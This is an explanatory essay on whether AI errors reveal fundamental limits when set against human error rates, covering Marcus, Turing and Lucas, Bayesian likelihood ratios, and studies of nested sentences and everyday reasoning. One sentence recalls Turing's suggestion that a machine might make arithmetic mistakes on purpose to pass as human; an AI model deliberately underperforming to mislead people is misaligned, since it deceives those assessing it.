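# Human error as a baseline for judging whether AI limitations are fundamental

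## The inference from model errors to a ceiling, and the reply that people err too

A human error baseline is the rate and kind of errors that people make on a task under stated conditions. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) use it to judge the mistakes of computer programs. When a program gets a simple sum wrong or invents a court case, a critic may conclude that it cannot really calculate or tell what is true. Some critics also conclude that no program built the same way ever will. A defender replies that people get sums wrong and misremember cases too, but are still intelligent. Versions of this exchange go back to at least 1950. Whether the defender has a point depends on the particular error, why people make it, and how much the critic was claiming.

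The programs at issue today are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a web of simple computing units, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between them as the network is trained to predict text. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A reasoning model is an LLM further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. According to *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), developers usually show the model curated examples of worked reasoning and then reward it for correct answers in fields where a program can check them. Users or developers can vary how many steps the same model writes, and so how much computation it uses on a question.

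### From a mistake to a ceiling

The skeptic first infers from an error that the system currently lacks some ability, then claims that developers cannot supply it with more data, more computing power or more training of the same sort. A failure that would persist despite all of these is a fundamental limitation, and the level of ability at which it stops an approach is a ceiling. The two claims need separate evidence, because a test run today can show that an ability is missing but bears only indirectly on what another few years of training would add.

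Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, set out both steps before LLMs became prominent. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which LLMs also rest. He wrote that deep learning needed too much data. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 and under 21 can say at once whether she has one, whereas networks of the time worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. What networks learned also transferred badly. A program that had mastered the brick-breaking game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Networks had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, and they struggled with inferences that go beyond what a text states. They made little use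 of prior knowledge, could not inherently tell causes from correlations, and relied on the world staying stable. They were also easy to fool. When two researchers slipped a distracting sentence into reading-comprehension passages, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Finally, Marcus complained that networks are opaque and hard to build into reliable systems.

Not everything on this list is an error. Opacity makes a system harder to trust or repair, but an opaque system could still always be right. More importantly, nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so the list on its own supports only the claim that abilities were missing in 2018.

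To support the further claim, Marcus returned to experiments he had run in 1997. He had trained small three-layer networks to output whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as examples. The networks handled other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, returning 14, for example, when given 15. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had never required the last output unit to turn on. Adding units or layers did not help. Marcus concluded that such networks can fill in between their training examples but cannot go beyond the space those examples cover, and he saw several of the ten limits as later symptoms of the same problem. Since deep learning had "as yet" no general solution to it, he argued, the field would need other kinds of methods to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar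 problems. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several, so the ceiling he had in mind applied only to deep learning.

The argument is that a failure seen in tiny networks in 1997 probably belongs to the method, because similar failures appeared in much larger networks twenty years later. This is reasonable evidence but far from proof, and part of the list is out of date. Marcus remarked that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning on questions such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, or whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin. Current LLMs routinely answer such questions, and they can use a newly coined word after a one-line definition. Complaints about opacity and vulnerability to deliberate fooling remain current.

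Whether the progress counts against him depends on what "the approach" covers. LLMs are deep learning by any ordinary definition, but their design was new in 2018 and developers have since added several kinds of training. If a skeptic narrows "the approach" to whatever failed most recently, or a defender widens it to any system containing a neural network, no result can prove either of them wrong. The claim that the approach has a ceiling means something only if someone says in advance which additions would still count as part of the same approach.

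### What "people err too" can establish

The reply that people err too covers two different arguments, and people who use it seldom say which one they mean.

In the diagnostic version of the reply, the defender argues that a model's error does not show that it lacks the ability, because people who plainly have the ability make the same error. For example, a student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves. Psychologists distinguish competence (what someone is able to do) from performance (what they do on a given occasion).

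The other is an existence proof. The defender can grant that a model lacks an ability, and even that it always will, but deny that this matters. Hardly anyone can repeat thirty random digits after hearing them once. This is a real incapacity, not a slip, yet people with this limit prove theorems and run hospitals. So lacking that ability cannot by itself keep a system from human-level work. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made roughly this argument about the facts that models invent.

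The diagnosis requires that the people who err have the ability in question, while the existence proof requires only that they do human-level work, even if they lack that ability.

Either argument refutes a universal claim such as "whatever makes this error lacks the ability" or "whatever has this flaw falls short of human-level work". One counterexample is enough, and any of billions of people could provide it. Skeptics often make universal claims of this kind in conversation, such as "it can't even do *this*, so it isn't reasoning".

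The existence proof shows only that a flaw is compatible with human-level work in some system, namely a person, who also checks results, takes notes, asks colleagues and learns from mistakes. Whether an LLM with the same flaw can reach that level depends on what else it has. A thermostat shares the human inability to repeat thirty digits, and that is no reason to expect human-level work from it. The diagnosis removes one reason to think an ability is absent but provides no evidence that it is present, so neither argument shows that current methods will succeed.

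Careful skeptics know this and do not rely on the universal claim. In 2025 a group at Apple published a paper on how reasoning models fail at long puzzles. Marcus welcomed it in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* and quoted one of its lead authors, Iman Mirzadeh, who denied arguing that people have no limits. Mirzadeh objected to the process he saw in the models' written-out steps, which he found neither logical nor intelligent. Marcus conceded that ordinary people share some of the limits in the Apple results, but said that AGI ought to be more reliable than people. Replying only that people fail too does not address either objection.

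### Turing's version, and what Lucas said back

The mathematician Alan Turing used the reply that people err too before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator, using only typed questions, tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing then answered a series of objections, including one from mathematical logic.

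Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing preferred a related result of his own because it concerns machines directly. Any digital computer with unlimited storage that is set up to answer yes-or-no questions must fail on some of them. For example, the computer can be given a description of a machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. For a suitably chosen description, which has a fairly simple relation to the computer itself, the computer will either answer wrongly or never answer. Those who pressed the objection took this to be a limitation of machines that the human intellect does not share.

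Turing first observed that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to any particular machine. He did not think that settled the matter, since a person who catches a machine in a wrong answer does feel superior to it. But he wrote that "we too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to be entitled to much satisfaction. The person has also beaten only one machine, and another might well answer the same question correctly.

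Turing's reply is closer to the existence proof than to the diagnosis. A theorem guarantees the computer's failure, so he could not call it a temporary lapse in an ability the machine really had. He could still say that something can give wrong answers and be a thinker. But the comparison is loose, because he set everyday human blunders beside a failure that the machine cannot avoid, and he did not show that people have an unavoidable failure of the same kind.

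Turing also did not treat human fallibility as a reason to expect machines to succeed. He offered a separate conjecture that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. His reply to critics who say that a machine will never do some particular thing did not mention human error either. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had met, which were ugly, built for one purpose and useless for any other, and that many of these limits came from very small storage.

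The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the best-known defence of the objection in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961). He later recalled in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003) that he had written the original paper in the wake of Turing's, to show that minds are not Turing machines, the idealised computers of Turing's theorem. The 1961 argument uses a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". A consistent machine cannot produce the formula for its own system as a truth, but a person standing outside the system can see that it is true. Adding the formula to the machine's axioms creates a new machine with a new formula of the same sort, and so on without end.

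Lucas replied to Turing's point about fallibility that the question was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and that one thing a mind can do and the machine cannot, however trivial, is enough to show that they differ. He answered the point about other machines by saying that he could find the gap in any single machine anyone named. He also considered the suggestion, which he credited to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. People do contradict themselves, but Lucas wrote that their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". People withdraw one of the conflicting claims when they notice the contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove every statement, and no sane person would assert them all.

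Lucas's critics challenged the human side of the comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects their objections. Lucas's argument requires people to be consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot establish theirs. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that if a formal system does match the human mind, it might be too complicated for anyone to construct its formula. C. H. Whiteley's 1962 objection uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he cannot consistently assert it, the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so but he can't. This gives people a limit with the same structure as the machine's, which Turing had not done. It makes the comparison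 much stronger, although according to the encyclopedia philosophers have continued to argue about it.

Even if Lucas was right, his conclusion would set no ceiling on what machines can usefully do. He granted that a machine might outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and that engineers might simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, though not every piece at once. His argument does include a proof that covers every repaired successor of the failing machine, whereas Marcus and other modern skeptics rely on test results and a track record.

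The contrast between mistakes and policies applies to LLMs better than the logic does. Lucas compared human contradictions to the occasional malfunctioning of a machine. Turing had already separated "errors of functioning", which are mechanical or electrical faults, from "errors of conclusion", where a machine working as designed produces a false output. He added that a machine that generalises from experience is bound to make errors of conclusion occasionally. An LLM's false answer is normally an error of this second kind, since the hardware has not failed. Many human errors also seem to come from ordinary thinking rather than a breakdown of it. Whether a person's mistake and a model's mistake are alike in this respect therefore has to be investigated, and cannot be inferred from the fact that both are wrong.

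### How much one error should count

Once the universal claim is gone, the question becomes one of degree: how far should an error raise one's confidence that an ability is missing? Probability theory gives a compact answer. Compare how likely the error is from a system without the ability with how likely it is from a system that has it:

P(error | ability missing) / P(error | ability present)

This quantity is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the prior odds that the ability is missing gives the odds after the error.

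Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds on whether a system lacks an ability, and that a system without it would make the error 95% of the time. If systems with the ability also make the error 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and observing the error raises the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to about 61%. If systems with the ability make the error only 2% of the time, the ratio is 47.5 and the probability rises to about 98%. A skeptic who shows that a system without understanding would be sure to fail the test therefore still needs to show how frequently systems with understanding fail it, which often matters more.

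A model's error on a test item is weak evidence against the model if most people also fail the item, and strong evidence if almost nobody does. The human baseline can therefore help skeptics as well as defenders. Marcus used it as a skeptic in 2018, when he recalled an early neural network that gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and noted that children rarely if ever make mistakes like that. He also wrote that no healthy person would mistake a turtle for a rifle, as an image classifier had done. In the turtle example, however, people and the model were not tested under equal conditions. Researchers had designed the turtle's surface to deceive that kind of network, and nobody had put comparable effort into a turtle that would deceive people.

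Weak evidence can add up. Five independent errors, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.58, would raise even odds to about ten to one, or 91%. But errors are seldom independent. If all five come from one quirk, such as trouble with counting, together they provide little more evidence than one of them does, so a long list of embarrassing failures may contain much less evidence than its length suggests.

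All of this concerns only whether the ability is missing now. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone is 98% sure it is missing and thinks that, if it is, there is a 30% chance that more of the same training could never supply it. The probability of a fundamental limitation is then 0.98 × 0.30, or about 29%. Pointing out that people err too can lower the 98%, but it doesn't change the 30%.

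### Do people stand in for systems that have the ability?

Using a human failure rate in the formula assumes that people are a fair sample of systems that have the ability. People could fail more or less often than such systems typically do.

Some of the people who fail a test may lack the ability themselves. Suppose 70% of the people tested have it and fail 10% of the time, while the other 30% lack it and fail 95% of the time. The group as a whole fails about 36% of the time. If a defender of the model compares the 95% rate with that figure, the ratio is about 2.7 and the evidence against the model looks weak. The right comparison is with the 10% rate, which gives a ratio of 9.5. Starting from even odds, the first ratio puts the probability that the model lacks the ability at 73%, and the second puts it at 90%. Taking the rate from people who have shown the ability elsewhere, for instance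 on easier items or after proper instruction, avoids this error, but published comparisons do not always allow that.

People who have the ability may also fail for reasons that no machine shares, such as fatigue, boredom or losing their place. Marcus argued in 2025 that people often fail for lack of memory, an excuse that LLMs with gigabytes of memory should not have. This is fair in principle, though gigabytes of storage are not the same as the working record a model can use while it answers a question. Where Marcus's point holds, the human error rate is too lenient a standard for machines, and replying that people err too would excuse too many of the machines' errors.

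The opposite mistake is to assume that a model with an ability will find the same tasks easy that people do. Millière and Rathkopf argue that tests designed for people rely on background assumptions about how people work, and that there is no prior reason to think these hold for LLMs. In one of their examples, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks into jars has to switch to larger jars because the ___ were too big, and the model must fill in "jars" or "glow sticks". An experimental model built by Geiping and colleagues can repeat an internal processing step as often as its users choose. After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", which is wrong, and after more it preferred "glow sticks". Its training hadn't changed, so the early failure came from too little computation, not from a missing ability. People rarely have that problem with a sentence this short, and comparing the model with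 a human failure rate near zero would have made its first answer look like much stronger evidence of a missing ability than it was.

A defender could abuse this argument by blaming every failure on some hidden obstacle. The glow-stick case is persuasive because someone removed the obstacle and the failure went away. Without such a demonstration, blaming an obstacle is a guess.

LLMs raise a further difficulty because they learn from human writing. A model may reproduce a common human mistake because the mistake is common in its training text, not because the model processes information as a person does. A machine could also imitate human error deliberately. Turing suggested that a machine playing his imitation game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy did not give it away. An interrogator would be wrong to treat those mistakes as evidence that the machine calculated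 as a person does.

### Four questions for each case

For any particular error, the comparison with people turns on these questions:

1. Do people fail at a similar rate under matched conditions, that is, with comparable instructions, practice, time, memory aids and ways to answer? Their rate is the evidence for the lower number in the likelihood ratio, and a rate from unmatched conditions can be wrong in either direction.
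2. Do they fail in the same way? A child who says "goed" and a network that produces "membled" have both got a past tense wrong, but the child has applied a rule of English where it does not belong. The things to compare are which items go wrong, what the wrong answers look like, how confident they are, and whether the errors come together.
3. Do they fail from a similar cause? The best evidence comes from changing the suspected cause, by giving people paper or giving a model more steps, and seeing whether the errors go away.
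4. Did the failure shrink in later models? This question bears most directly on whether an ability can be gained. If a limitation is fundamental, the failure should persist while developers add data, computing power and training. Where it has shrunk, the source of the improvement matters, because a model that now hands its sums to a calculator has not shown that training alone would have taught it arithmetic.

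## Nested sentences: testing models and people under the same conditions

The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one clause in the middle of another, which linguists call centre embedding. Each verb has to agree in number with its own subject, so "holds" is singular to match "man" and "are" is plural to match "keys". Readers therefore have to remember "keys" through the inner clause until they reach "are".

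Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky treat nested sentences as a standard example of recursion, in which a rule applies to its own output. A noun phrase can contain a clause, the clause can contain another noun phrase, and so on, so a finite set of rules can produce an unlimited number of sentences. Some of these linguists have suggested that only humans are capable of recursion. Critics of neural networks had long held that the networks only learn which words tend to occur together. Subject-verb agreement provides a simple test of this claim, because a verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer. A network that had only learned to match the verb to the nearest noun would predict "hold" instead of "holds" after "the man near the cabinets".

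### People above chance, models below it

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) first studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older kind of language model that processes text word by word and carries forward an internal state. It was trained on about 80 million words of Italian from Wikipedia. By switching off its 1,300 internal units, they found that very few kept track of whether a distant subject was singular or plural until the verb appeared. Across 20 networks of the same design, removing the two most important units was enough, on average, to reduce performance to chance when a singular noun stood between a plural subject and its verb.

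The researchers reasoned that such a small mechanism could keep track of only one distant subject at a time. They therefore expected the network to match the outer verb of a nested sentence to its subject, but to fail on the inner verb if extra words separated it from its own subject too. They tested this on four types of sentence. In the table, the tested verb is in italics, and the results for nested sentences are for cases where one subject is singular and the other plural.

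| Sentence type | Example (translated from Italian) | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy *loves* … | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy *knows* … | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Short nested | The son that the boy *observes* avoids … | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than on successive sentences |
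| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers *loves* avoids … | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance |

The human participants were 61 psychology students in Milan, all native Italian speakers. Each judged 540 sentences over two sessions of about 45 minutes. A third of the sentences contained a singular verb where a plural was needed, or the reverse, a third were acceptable, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistake. The words appeared one at a time, two per second. The students knew they were looking for violations, began each session with 40 practice sentences that included every type, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

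People did better than chance on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, but only marginally (p = 0.028). The network did worse than chance because it usually gave that verb the number of the outer subject. Otherwise, people and the network made similar errors. Both made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is always further from its subject. Both also made more errors on nested sentences when the two subjects differed in number.

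*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) then tested eight transformers. The transformer is the design behind nearly all current LLMs, and it can draw on every earlier word directly instead of relying on a running state. On short nested sentences in English, the largest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, made almost no errors. With three more words, such as "near the cabinet", between the inner subject and its verb, the model did worse than chance on that verb.

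The GPT-2 models fell below chance in only one of the eight combinations of singular and plural, where a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns ("The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are"). An earlier version of the paper was titled *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), but the researchers had not tested any new people. They compared GPT-2 models reading English with the earlier results from the Milan students, who had read Italian. Two Italian transformers did badly even on short nested sentences, which the researchers attributed to too little training.

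### Lampinen's re-test

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed to a more serious mismatch. The students had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the beginning of a sentence and no indication of the task. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023), he gave DeepMind's model Chinchilla several example sentences before each test item. Millière reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that Chinchilla then outperformed the students even on the hardest sentences. Millière and Rathkopf add that models given such examples also handled deeper nesting than the students had faced.

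Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers. Even after practice sentences, the students seem to have been near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, so their above-chance result was probably due in part to learning during the experiment. A person new to the task who is guessing will be wrong about half the time, so a single wrong answer from a model has a likelihood ratio of at most about 2. A long run of wrong answers in the same direction would be stronger evidence, because guessing is unlikely to produce one.

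The re-test gave Chinchilla examples that GPT-2 had not received, but Chinchilla is also a much larger model, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the examples. Size alone had not solved the problem, however. Millière notes that GPT-3, also far larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance on the same kind of sentence. All these models are now outdated, and the dispute is more useful as a lesson in method than as a measure of current systems. In 2024 Millière wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4 hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, although ordinary fluency is weak evidence about long nested sentences, which people seldom write.

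Even with the examples, conditions differed in ways that favoured the models. The researchers scored a model by checking whether it gave "holds" or "hold" the higher probability. The students had to notice a wrong verb as the words went past, without being able to look back, and then answer within a second and a half. The researchers also counted only missed violations as agreement errors, so a student who tended to call doubtful sentences correct would have scored badly for reasons unrelated to grammar.

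Results can depend heavily on how the models answer. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues reported that versions of GPT-3, when asked directly whether sentences were grammatical, had low accuracy, unlike the human participants. Hu and colleagues tested language models on the same sentences by comparing probabilities. Millière reports that these models scored at or near the maximum on most types of grammar, except centre embedding, where people were also near chance. Dentella's group objected that nobody can measure such probabilities in a person, so the comparison is unfair in a new way. That is a reasonable objection to comparing scores, but the models still distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

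### Whose failures get excused

Chomsky gave the distinction between competence and performance its standard form in 1965. He defined competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance as what the speaker actually says and understands, given limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue. Nested sentences show why he wanted the distinction. Hardly anyone can follow "The nurse that the boy that the dog bit called arrived". Chomskyan linguists hold that English speakers know the rule for embedding clauses, and that the rule allows this sentence, but that understanding it takes more memory than speakers have.

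The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. On his approach, researchers should match the test conditions and consider what else limits each system before concluding from a machine's failure that it lacks an ability. Chomsky's definition of competence is hard to apply to machines because it seems to require that they know something. Millière and Rathkopf therefore define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets that standard.

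Psychologists who study people use the distinction both to excuse failures and to discount successes, such as a pass gained by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf accuse LLM researchers of using it almost exclusively to discount successes. Unless someone can justify the difference, they argue, it suggests anthropocentric bias, which means holding LLMs to human standards without good reason. They call the particular mistake "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failed test always reveals a missing ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused the failure. They suspect that researchers have a respectable motive, which is to avoid crediting LLMs with human qualities too easily.

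In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human ability. Someone shows this bias if they expect a model to get every nested sentence right before crediting it with grammar, but overlook the mistakes people make on the same sentences. Lampinen's reanalysis shows that the picture is inflated in this case, because people performed close to chance when they first saw these sentences.

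The Milan study treated the students' and the network's errors differently, and the evidence partly justifies this. The students made more errors than the network on the easy successive sentences, which Lakretz and colleagues attributed to unrelated factors such as lapses of attention. They took the network's errors on long nested sentences to show that it had no genuinely recursive process. The students' errors on the short successive sentences did not depend significantly on whether the two subjects differed in number, which is what one would expect from wandering attention. The network's errors followed the grammar closely, and the researchers had predicted them from its internal workings. Inattention also pushes answers towards chance, so it cannot explain a score well below chance.

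Lakretz and colleagues also considered human limits. They suggested that the network and people might differ only in degree, with the network able to track one distant subject and people able to track two but not three. If so, the LSTM's failure does not separate systems that have recursion from systems that lack it.

### Telling an excuse from an explanation

Lampinen's examples may have taught Chinchilla the task during the test, but the students also had practice and hundreds of rounds of feedback. If the model is tested without examples, it has to be compared with unpractised people, who did poorly. A few examples are unlikely to teach the whole of English agreement, but they could teach a shortcut such as "make the first verb agree with the second noun", which gives the right inner verb in every long nested sentence of this design without any grasp of nesting. The students could have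 learned the same shortcut.

Testing sentences structured differently from the examples would help to separate these possibilities. In a more deeply nested sentence, the first verb belongs to a later noun, so the shortcut fails. The model's reported success on deeper nesting is therefore some evidence that it used more than this shortcut, though it does not rule out every other shortcut.

Defenders can also stretch "ideal conditions" to include almost any amount of help, and with enough help, the success comes from the help rather than the system being tested. Millière and Rathkopf require that a supposed obstacle make performance worse and be conceptually separate from the ability under test. For instance, having to state which of two sentences is better English is separate from being sensitive to the difference. They also count a failure as incidental if its cause lies outside the parts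 of the system that produce success in normal circumstances.

By that standard, the LSTM's errors can't be excused as mere performance. The few units that let it handle a distant subject in simple sentences are the same ones that run out of capacity in long nested sentences, so the limit is in the mechanism itself. Human difficulty with nesting is also harder to dismiss as mere performance if it comes from the process that matches subjects to verbs rather than from a separate memory store. Lakretz and colleagues said in 2022 that the transformers' internal mechanisms were poorly understood, so the argument about those models had to rest on behavioural tests.

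Researchers can sometimes look inside a network for an ability that doesn't show in its answers. In work that Millière describes, Giulianelli and colleagues found the internal activity that encoded a subject's number in an LSTM. When the network was about to choose the wrong verb, they shifted this activity slightly towards the correct number, and accuracy improved. This shows that the network uses the information, but it is weaker evidence that the network could have chosen correctly alone, because the researchers had steered it towards the right answer. Nanda and colleagues found clearer evidence in a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Millière and Rathkopf report that it had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it. Its scores on new sums improved once further training had removed those answers.

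Anyone who blames a model's failure on nested sentences on missing instructions should say so before the re-test and give the model help that contains neither the answers nor a usable shortcut. They should also give the same help to a second model that has shown no other sign of the ability. If the second model improves just as much, the help probably supplies the ability being tested. If only the first model improves, and the improvement carries over to new words and new structures, the missing instructions explain its earlier failure. Both people and the model should take the test with and without practice, because the original mistake was comparing practised people with an unprepared model.

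## Everyday reasoning that changes with irrelevant details

If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting that is north of Ali. Anyone who understands compass directions should be able to answer a question about either case, since the two have the same structure. When an LLM gets one right and the other wrong, skeptics infer that it is matching the question to familiar patterns in text rather than reasoning.

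The inference assumes that real reasoning uses what cognitive scientists call world models, which are internal representations that preserve the structure of things in the world and how they affect one another. In such a model, "north of" means the same thing whether the object is a city or a painting. A pattern matcher responds to the whole situation as described, so swapping the object can change its answer.

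Some researchers also regard this sensitivity as a lasting limit. A content effect occurs when changing the subject matter of a reasoning problem, but not its logical form, changes the answer. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classes content effects and other human-like biases as "fundamental" failures, rooted in the models' design and training. But people show content effects too, so if the effects prove that LLMs do not reason, they should prove the same about people.

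### Cards, Moses and syllogisms

In 1968 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, marked D, F, 3 and 7, and gave them the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. He asked which cards they had to turn over to test the rule. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Most people chose D, but they chose 3 far more often than 7.

The same puzzle is much easier with a familiar rule. If the cards stand for customers in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people see that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time.

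People can also overlook details that do matter. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Moses fits the biblical setting well enough that people don't notice the wrong name.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of three kinds and gave them to several LLMs and nearly a thousand people recruited online. The easiest kind asked what follows from a premise, such as that puddles are bigger than seas. Both people and models did well on these whether or not the premise was believable. The second kind asked whether an argument was logically valid. For example, "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors" is invalid. Replacing "are professors" with "write essays" makes the conclusion more believable, but the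 argument is still invalid. Both people and models tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions.

The third kind was Wason's task. People and models again did better with realistic rules, although people overall did not score significantly above chance. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and made somewhat different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards named in the rule, while the models did this less and more often picked a card to which the "if" part of the rule did not apply, though this difference depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers.

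These results are dated, since they come from 2022 and 2023 models, including Chinchilla and GPT-3.5. The similarity also does not show that the effects have the same cause in people and models. Lampinen and colleagues suggested that LLMs might have copied bad inferences from human writing. Alternatively, relying on content might help an LLM predict text because most text is believable, just as it helps people because most situations they face are familiar.

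### The soup on the table

People may reason with world models in ordinary life even if they don't on unusual tasks like logic puzzles. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, therefore tested 142 people and 46 LLMs on short everyday scenarios. They wrote 433 questions in 11 categories, covering compass directions, the position of objects relative to a person, and what happens when someone bumps, fills, heats or throws something. Each question had a blank and two possible answers. Some asked for the outcome of an action, and others gave the outcome and asked for the cause. The people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in January 2025, each answered 55 questions by choosing the answer they thought more likely. The researchers excluded another 20 people for failing attention checks or answering too fast.

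On average, people chose the answer the researchers counted as correct 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small changes in wording made a large difference. When told that the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, 85% of people said the soup gets warmer. When told that the soup is on the table instead, only 31% said it gets colder. Yet when people were told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, 95% correctly chose the table.

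The table below shows some of the questions and the preferences of Gemma 3 27B, one of the 42 models in the study whose internal workings are open to outside researchers.

| Scenario | Answer counted as correct | People correct | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup on the stove; Ali turns on the stove; the soup gets … | warmer | 85% | Right |
| Soup on the table; Ali turns on the stove; the soup gets … | colder | 31% | Wrong |
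| Soup on the …; Ali turns on the stove; the soup gets colder | table | 95% | Wrong |
| A box is east of Ali; Ali turns around; the box is … Ali | east of | 36% | Wrong |
| A painting is left of Ali; Ali turns around; the painting is … Ali | right of | 50% | Right |
| A wine glass is on the floor; Ali touches it; the glass … | doesn't break | 94% | Wrong |
| A bowling ball is close to Ali; Ali throws it; the ball is … Ali | close to | 10% | Wrong |

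To measure how closely models resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan averaged human accuracy within each category, separately for questions about causes and outcomes. They compared these 22 averages with how strongly a model preferred the correct answers. For Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, the correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both Gemma and people did well when an action had its usual effect, and worse when a small change meant the action had no effect.

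Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people, like LLMs, rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday causal reasoning. They argue that this is neither shallow nor a fallback, because everyday outcomes usually depend on details that an abstract model would leave out. They also cite Lupyan's earlier work on odd and even numbers, which found that people who can state the rule correctly are slower to judge that 798 is even and often call it odd. Many who get it right still say that it is "less even" than 400.

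### Are the human errors really errors?

The soup question is a weaker example than it first appears. Readers usually assume that details in a story are there for a reason. If someone turns on a stove and the next question is about soup, it is natural to expect the soup to go on the stove, which makes "warmer" a sensible answer. Also, soup already at room temperature would not get colder on the table.

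The same objection applies to Studdiford and Lupyan's second set of questions, in which only the object changed. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when it was stew. The researchers treat the object as irrelevant, but people reheat stew on a stove and usually drink coffee hot from a cup. A careful reader filling in the rest of the story could reach different answers without reasoning badly.

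Other questions have doubtful answers. The bowling-ball question seems to assume that nobody can throw a bowling ball far. Another question asks whether wine spills on the table or the floor when a glass on the table falls over. The researchers counted "table" as correct, and 45% of people agreed, but wine can easily end up on the floor. Participants had been told to pick the likelier answer, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

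The compass questions are much less ambiguous. A box does not move from east to west when Ali turns around, yet only 36% of people answered correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The others seem to have rotated the compass directions along with Ali. This mistake is systematic, and no generous reading of the story makes their answer correct.

The evidence for a difference between cities and paintings is weaker. People averaged 64% on compass questions about distant places and 58% on those about nearby objects, but the two categories also contained different kinds of question, such as whether someone walking south is getting closer to Milwaukee. When the wording matches, the difference can disappear or reverse. On questions using "east", 33% of people were right about Milwaukee and 31% about a painting. On questions using "north", 50% were right about Milwaukee and 65% about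 a box. Each question received only about 18 answers on average, so these figures are imprecise.

To check whether people were just careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people (the methods section says 49) and repeated questions they had got wrong. People's scores on the first and second attempts correlated at 0.60, and the odds of a wrong second answer were about 3.8 times as high if the first had been wrong. It is unclear what the comparison was for the odds figure, because the paper describes repeating only the questions people had missed. The consistency is good evidence against random guessing, but the retest cannot separate faulty reasoning from a different reading of the question. Someone who takes the soup story to mean that Ali is heating the soup will probably take it that way twice.

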